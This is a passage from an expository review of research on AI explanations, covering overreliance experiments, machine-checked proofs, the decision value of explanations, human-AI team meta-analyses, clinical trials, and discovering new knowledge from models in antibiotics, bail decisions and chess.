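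*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that in experiments by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase overreliance. Participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations, and those who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the evidence.

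### Proofs that a computer has checked

When an answer cites a document, people must still judge whether the document supports the claim. In mathematics, a computer can make that judgement. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, even the best method would need exponentially many steps as n grows. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

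Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. The program accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions and established results. People still have to trust the program and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't need to trust the AI that found the proof, know how it found it, or consider its record on other problems. A checked proof is as complete an epistemic justification as an answer can have. Durán and Formanek worry about computations too long for anyone to survey, but that matters little here because a separate program can check every step.

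A proof can justify a result without anyone understanding why the result is true. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore requires each submission to the 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. A Lean proof of a theorem would be just as valid if its authors couldn't explain it, but the video tests whether they can give other people the reasons, which is closer to interpersonal justification.

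### Whether people can check the answer

In 3-SAT, finding an assignment that satisfies all the conditions may be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help people make decisions to the extent that they make answers easy to check. Suppose an AI tells someone that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, because if the drawn route fails, another may still work.

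Most of the explanations researchers have tested don't allow this kind of check. Highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trustworthy biography of Einstein confirms where he was born. Highlighting the cheerful phrases in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Feature attribution usually can't confirm an answer either, though it may expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. More often, the AI is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, or right for a reason that looks foolish, as in Hal's case.

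Fok and Weld collected 29 tests of AI explanations in decision-making and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow people to verify the answer? | Did the pair do better than either alone? | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differed. One group of tests used trivia questions and mazes, and the other used predictions about loans, crime and income. Many outcomes in the second group depend partly on chance, so no explanation could have verified those predictions in advance.

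One of the five successes came from experiments that varied how hard the answer was to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the AI suggested the wrong exit in a fifth of the test mazes. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

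The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, although the researchers had predicted that it would help in the 25 × 25 mazes. In 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the risk of trusting the AI. The path saves much more effort in a large maze than in a small one. A second experiment supports this account. When the AI gave the same path in words, such as "left, left, up", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In a later experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for correct answers.

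These results show that a checkable explanation can work under favourable conditions. Here, every wrong suggestion came with an error that anyone could recognise, but language models can explain a wrong answer without making such an error.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, but they told participants in this group that a second AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes produced objections to wrong answers, and the researchers left those in.

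| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (implied by the rows above) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the last row shows that the groups made different kinds of errors. People with the AI explanation accepted many wrong answers but made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. People with the three paragraphs caught most of the wrong answers but rejected about one in six of the right ones. The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

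Muralidharan and colleagues' second AI would, much like the model in this experiment, argue for an answer that another system has already given. Their proposal has safeguards that these participants lacked, including a doctor to check the facts. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the task, and the group with AI explanations had no access to the article. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a justification by how many people accept it.

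A better measure has to credit a justification for exposing wrong answers as well as for confirming right ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one that divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the person judging it would have got the verdict right without the justification. They measure how often the verdict is correct with the justification in each group, then average the four results:

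v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for an average of 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, that person's average is still 0.5, although their ordinary accuracy would be 90%.

The researchers first compared people with language models as judges. Nineteen students assessed answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped. The researchers then used three language models as judges for the larger tests because the models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'.

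Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. This may be partly because stronger models fail on harder questions, which a division into four groups only partly corrects for. But the pattern also appeared during the training of a single small model, Tulu 3.1. Of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the judges would have missed without a justification, they caught 72% before the model was trained towards responses people prefer and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound more fluent.

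Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more orderly style did not reliably help, nor did making the less confident ones sound uncertain, but adding new information helped. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Checking claims this way requires a fact-checker with more knowledge than the model it checks, and one may not exist for the most capable models.

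## Whether an explanation improves a decision

A chemist who receives a prediction usually has to use it to make a decision, such as whether to spend money making a compound. An explanation is informative if it improves that decision. Its value is the expected payoff (the average result over many decisions of the same kind) when the chemist has both the prediction and the explanation, minus the expected payoff with the prediction alone.

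### What information is worth

Suppose that making a compound is worth +10 if it is active, meaning that it has the intended effect on a disease, and −4 if it isn't. Not making it is worth 0. If 30% of the candidates are active, making one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 on average, so a chemist who knows nothing else should make them all.

A model now divides the candidates into two groups by score. The high-scoring group contains 40% of the candidates, and 60% of that group are active, compared with 10% of the low-scoring group. Making a compound is worth 4.4 on average in the high group and −2.6 in the low group, so the chemist makes only the high group. Averaged over all the candidates, the payoff rises to 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76.

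An explanation might then let the chemist split the high group in half. The table compares two such explanations with the other cases.

| What the chemist knows | What the chemist makes | Average payoff per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual compounds | Everything | 0.20 |
| The score | The high group | 1.76 |
| The score, and which half of the high group is 90% active and which is 30% | Both halves | 1.76 |
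| The score, and which half of the high group is 95% active and which is 25% | The 95% half | 1.86 |
| Which compounds are active | The active compounds | 3.00 |

Information has value only when it changes an action. Making a compound is worthwhile when its chance of being active is above 4/14, or about 29%. With the 90/30 split, both halves are above that threshold, so the chemist makes the same compounds as before and gains nothing, despite knowing much more about each one. With the 95/25 split, one half falls below the threshold, so the chemist stops making those compounds and the payoff rises by 0.10.

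The value of an explanation therefore also depends on the decision. If the laboratory could make only a fifth of the candidates, a chemist with the score alone would have to choose at random within the high group, for an average payoff of 0.2 × 4.4 = 0.88. A chemist who also knew the 90/30 split could make only the 90% half and raise the payoff to 1.72. Explanations can also do harm if people misread them. If a chemist with no such limit mixed up the two halves and made only the 30% half, the payoff would be 0.04 instead of 1.76.

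### The limit for an ideal reasoner

In this example, the chemist sees only the score. In practice, he or she can usually also see the compound's structure, which is what the model used. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal reasoner in this position gains nothing from an explanation:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

Here x is the input, ŷ is the model's prediction, z is an explanation computed from those two, and R is the best expected payoff achievable with the information in brackets. The ideal reasoner could work out z from x and ŷ, so any decision rule that uses z has an equivalent that doesn't. If x includes everything the model used, the prediction adds nothing either.

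The ideal reasoner knows how often every combination of inputs and outcomes occurs. Chemists consult models because they don't know this. The proof therefore implies that the value of explanations lies in helping people with limited knowledge, time and attention use information they already have. It also limits how much an explanation can help, because a person with the explanation can't do better on average than the ideal reasoner does with x.

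Guo and colleagues use this ceiling to define two quantities that researchers can estimate before showing anyone an explanation. One is the difference between the ceiling and the best payoff without any information about the case. The other is the difference between the ceiling and the best payoff anyone could get from knowing only what people decide unaided. If either is small, no explanation can help much. Measuring the actual gain requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the explanation or not. If people have information that the model lacks, such as a doctor's impression of a patient, the calculation of the ceiling has to include it.

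One study measured how much explanations could improve a decision about whether to perform an invasive biopsy, using chest X-rays and hospital records. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise, and no biopsy scored 0.5. Ideal use of the patient data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. Someone who saw only the explanation could not achieve most of that gain. Similar past cases contained more of the useful information than LIME or SHAP scores, but still far less than the patient data.

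Another test used features from a sparse autoencoder as the explanation. Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of a human judge, had to decide whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments. The top three features contained nearly all the information needed, but the judge didn't make full use of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five.

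### People and models together

In early studies, people who saw a model's predictions with explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the improvement may not have depended on understanding the explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight of these studies and found that the model alone would have done better still in every one. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, but the model was right 87.0% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy.

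Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either words that LIME had identified as influential or phrases that a researcher had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. After screening, each condition had about 100 people.

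On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. With the model's recommendation and confidence, people reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding an explanation did not change this significantly (88%). The other two tasks gave the same pattern. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little.

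Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the two review tasks and found that the explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People's unaided decisions already contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations, so a pilot study without explanations could have predicted the result. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which people judge badly on their own. Highlighting the words that LIME scored highest raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on the explanation being right.

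Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how often people and models do better together. They measured each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

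| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people saw an explanation | −0.25 |
| The same, where they saw no explanation | −0.21 |

People usually performed better with AI help than without it, but relying only on the person or only on the AI, whichever was better, would have worked better still. Neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference. The comparison for explanations is indirect, because the experiments with and without them also differed in their tasks and participants.

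People and AI together did best when people alone were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time, people classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. Their accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with help, still below the AI's 73%.

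In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

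This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. They do not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone.

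Combinations fall short partly because people leave much of the AI's information unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimated this for an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to recognise deepfake videos. The model's predictions alone could provide about 65% of the improvement that the available information allowed, and people's own judgements about 15%. After people had seen the model's predictions, their judgements provided only about 30%.

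### Trials with doctors

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who may know too little to check an explanation. Recent trials with doctors have given mixed results.

| Participants and task | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |
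| 101 radiologists, varied cases | Baseline | 5.0 points above baseline | 12.2 points above baseline |
| 20 physicians, response to lung cancer treatment | 57% | Not measured | 65% |

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports the neurosurgeons' result, in which adding an attribution map to the prediction made no significant difference. The lung cancer trial, in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, gave physicians predictions and SHAP scores together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, compared predictions with and without explanations. Participants found the AI support useful, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

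*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an AI's explanations than without them (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, and the AI could name and locate the visual signs that dermatologists use. With explanations, 34 of the 76 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. But they always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the gain may come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember such images poorly. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

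The radiologists' gain was larger. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases, after randomly assigning them to four groups. One group had no help. The other three saw different output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group given the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The group given the list was only 2.5 points more accurate than the group with no help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

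Some of the 7.2 points may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after adjustment for whether the advice was right. It was not significant in the cases where all the formats gave right advice or all gave wrong advice, though the advice also had less room to help in those cases.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with showing the diagnosis at the top of a list. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost no explanation, and 63% to 80% of the time when it headed a list. The reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis came from cases where GPT-4 was right, in which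 radiologists accepted its advice more often. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

### Measuring over-reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of its correct recommendations that they reject. How often people agree with the AI is a poor substitute for these measures because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, people can do well with an accurate system simply by complying with it.

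Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose a person answering yes-or-no questions follows 90% of an AI's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. An explanation makes the AI more persuasive, and the figures rise to 95% and 65%. The person is no better at telling right advice from wrong, but their accuracy can still change, depending on how often the AI is right.

| How often the AI is right | Person's accuracy before | Person's accuracy after |
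|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 50.0% |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found a result similar to the first row. The AI was right in 75% of trials and based its advice on more than one type of data. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall advice, 63.1% when they also saw separate advice from each type of data, 63.9% when they saw explanations instead, and 66.9% when they saw both. The added information made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

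*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, compares people with an ideal reasoner facing the same task and divides their lost payoff into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from failing to tell when to follow it. Telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second, they need information that differs between good and bad advice.

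### Remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations are of the second type and have often failed. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which predictions from a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

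Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, their system explained only the recommended answer. When it was below about 89%, the system also highlighted evidence for the alternative. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the low-confidence half, where people saw this extra evidence. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that a person who doubts the AI still has to solve the problem, and that people also needed to catch the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

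The best-known remedy of the other type is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's habit of accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that such designs help but make systems less pleasant to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in maze experiments that making answers easier to check also helped. But any remedy that makes people more sceptical can increase under-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was the more common and more serious mistake.

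Explanations can instead direct attention to information people are missing. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposed measuring how much each piece of information could improve people's existing decisions, and designing explanations around the pieces that could improve them most. Guo, Wu and colleagues turned this into a method called ILIV-SHAP. Ordinary SHAP shows how much each feature contributes to a prediction, whereas ILIV-SHAP shows how much each feature contributes to the improvement the prediction could make to people's own decisions.

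They tested it with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's help. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised the year of remodelling and the quality of materials as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales. One model used all six features, and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the data for the six-feature model so that both models had an average error of about 14%.

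With the six-feature model, people reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 5.88 points when they also saw SHAP scores. Highlighting the features that ILIV-SHAP identified raised the reduction to 6.94 points. With the four-feature model, which had less to add to people's own judgement, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all the ways of presenting that model.

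Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they had disguised two features and so knew in advance what people would miss. In other settings, developers would first have to collect people's unaided decisions to learn what they miss. The researchers also collected such decisions to calculate their highlights. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to written records by training language models to find information in the text that was not used in existing decisions.

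## Learning something new from a model

The highlighted features in the house-price experiment helped people notice something they had missed, but an estate agent would have known it already. Informativeness also has a stronger sense, in which people use a model to discover a fact about the world that nobody knew. To do this, researchers train a model that predicts an outcome well, extract a pattern that people can state or at least learn, check that the pattern is new, and test it on fresh data or by experiment.

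Accurate prediction is only the first step in learning something new from a model. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions a neural network that predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays evidently contained signs of damage that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers could not isolate those signs, so doctors didn't learn what to look for.

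### A class of antibiotics

Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues completed all four steps in a 2024 *Nature* study. They measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They then trained graph neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict the effects of 12,076,365 compounds.

Among the compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the researchers looked for "rationales", parts of a molecule that the networks score highly on their own. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, identifies the method as Monte Carlo tree search. The search trims a molecule in many different orders and focuses on the orders that have left high-scoring fragments so far. If a network gives a 30-atom compound a score of 0.90 and a 12-atom fragment of it 0.85, the other 18 atoms matter little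 to the prediction, and chemists can look for more compounds that contain the fragment. Compounds with the same rationale form a predicted class.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the predicted classes. Two compounds with a shared rationale worked in cultures and in infected mice. Their class acts against *S. aureus* that resists the antibiotic methicillin and enterococci that resist vancomycin.

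The rationale identifies a structure but doesn't explain how it kills bacteria. According to the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, the researchers have fairly strong evidence that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy. Success in mice doesn't establish that a compound will work as a drug in people. The nonprofit Phare Bio planned to study the compounds' chemical properties and possible clinical use.

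A model can also find a promising antibiotic without any explanation. The 2026 review contrasts this study with the earlier discovery of halicin by a black-box model. Halicin's Tanimoto similarity to known antibiotics is only about 0.21, meaning that about 21% of the structural features found in either molecule are found in both. This score measures how new halicin's structure is, although the review treats it as a sign that the discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation. A rationale adds a claim about a whole class of compounds, which chemists can test on compounds they haven't made yet. The two compounds in this study would still have worked in the laboratory even if the rationale had misdescribed the network's computation.

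### Faces and the decision to jail

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the police photograph alone.

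Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants that the network ranked highest and lowest, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences. The network predicts how judges behave, not how defendants do, so this claim differs from the one about recognising criminals by their faces. Demographic features and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network had also detected something else.

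To find out which facial features the first network used to predict detention, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network that generates realistic faces. They altered a face step by step to change its predicted chance of detention, for instance from 13% to 41%, while changing as little else as possible. Comparing real photographs would work poorly because they differ in too many ways at once. Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no features, all equally likely to be yes or no, and only one affects the outcome. Two random cases will differ in ten features on average, which leaves about ten possible explanations.

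They showed each of 54 people 50 pairs of these faces and paid them for guessing which face had the higher predicted chance. People began close to random guessing and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. With real photographs, accuracy had stayed at about 51% even after practice. Nearly 40% of the people then said the faces differed in how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers made new pairs from cases matched on grooming and showed them to 52 other people. About 22% of their comments described a wider or fuller face. Judges were more likely to release people who looked better groomed or had a wider or fuller face.

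Other participants rated the photographs for both features on nine-point scales. The researchers could then calculate R², the share of variation that a set of features explains.

| Features included | R² for the network's predictions | R² for the judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Heavy face | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Both | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| Both, with demographics, known facial traits and people's guesses | 0.273 | 0.022 |

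The figures for judges are small partly because individual decisions are hard to predict from anything in the data. The two new features account for about 28% of the combined explanatory power of all the features. They still leave most of the network's predictions unexplained, and the researchers expect that further rounds would reveal more features.

The evidence is stronger for a heavy face than for grooming. Each extra point on the heavy-face scale goes with a 2.3-point fall in the detention rate when analyzed on its own, and a 2.2-point fall when the analysis includes the other variables. For grooming, including the other variables shrinks the fall from 2.0 points to 1.0, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

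To find out whether professionals already knew about these features, the researchers questioned 15 people from a public defender's office and a legal aid society. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned no aspect of a defendant's appearance except race. They also looked at pairs of real photographs and guessed whom the judge had jailed. In predicting the judge's decisions, their guesses had an R² of 0.0165, the network's predictions had 0.0166, and the two combined had 0.0338. If the professionals had been responding to the same things as the network, the combined figure would have been well below the sum of the other two. This comparison used only 360 guesses.

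These links do not establish that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release someone. They remained after Ludwig and Mullainathan allowed for signs of drug use, poor mental health and poverty. In a further experiment, members of the public who played the judge and saw randomly altered faces were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. That supports a causal effect on people in general, but real judges may behave differently, and the researchers leave the question open.

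### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

The judges study treated the network as a black box and worked from its predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have also looked for new knowledge in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many concepts human players use could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

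The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. In each position, AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves. The researchers took the sequence it rated best and several inferior ones, then searched for a direction along which the best-rated sequence scored at least as high as the others at every step. They favoured directions that used few of the network's activations. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

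The researchers then tested whether another player could learn the resulting candidates, and 97.6% of them failed. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

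A novelty test removed another 27.1% of those that remained. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the error is 0.30 with human games and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of patterns they tried.

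Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's intended moves, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

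In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defences around the opposing king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This weakness later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a lasting advantage. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, so any novelty was in the combination. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to describe, and their method produces examples instead of written definitions, so a grandmaster may learn a concept without being able to state it.

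The improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it appears from the percentages. The researchers compared their network students with others trained on random positions, but they had no such control group for the grandmasters. Some of the gain could have come from the grandmasters realising that the puzzles called for strange moves, or from the second set of puzzles being easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

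In the preprint, the researchers also tested whether concept directions affect play. When they strengthened a direction inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on the corresponding theme. They used strategic themes that people had already labelled, so the result supports the method more than it supports any particular new concept.

### Comparing the evidence

| Study | Novelty | Transfer to people | Success on new cases | Experiment |
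|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | A structural class not previously known as antibiotics | Not measured | Active compounds more common in predicted classes | Two compounds worked in cultures and mice |
| Judges | Known features explained 22.3% of the network's predictions | 67% accuracy on altered faces after practice | Similar results on 19,009 cases held back until the end | Members of the public, not judges |
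| Chess | Concepts fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games | Puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47% | Student networks improved on unseen positions | No trial of whether grandmasters won more games |

Whether a pattern is new depends on what the researchers compare it with. An idea missing from 17,184 human chess positions could still appear in a book, and 15 legal workers in one survey can't represent everything their profession knows. Teaching people a pattern also doesn't show that it is true, because they can learn a false rule as easily as a true one. This is less of a worry in chess, since AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its moves are sound. The laboratory result is the most direct evidence from the three studies, but it covers only the compounds and conditions tested.

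### Patterns that hold only in the model or the data

The main danger is that a pattern may accurately describe the model or its dataset but not be true of the world. McCloskey and colleagues found this in networks that had learned chemical fragments that only appeared alongside the ones responsible for binding. A researcher who published a theory of binding based on those fragments would have been wrong, even if the explanation was perfectly faithful to the model.

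People can also see patterns that aren't in the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto inkblots, so they had independent participants name the features instead of doing it themselves. They also tested the procedure on a network that predicted age, where they knew the right answer, and 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. For the new features, they checked the ratings against the judges' actual decisions as well as the network's predictions, because a feature could match the network's errors.

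Researchers who try enough models on the same data will eventually find a pattern by chance. To guard against this, Ludwig and Mullainathan left their final set of cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper. The main results held up on those cases, but the cases came from the same county, so they provide little evidence about judges elsewhere.

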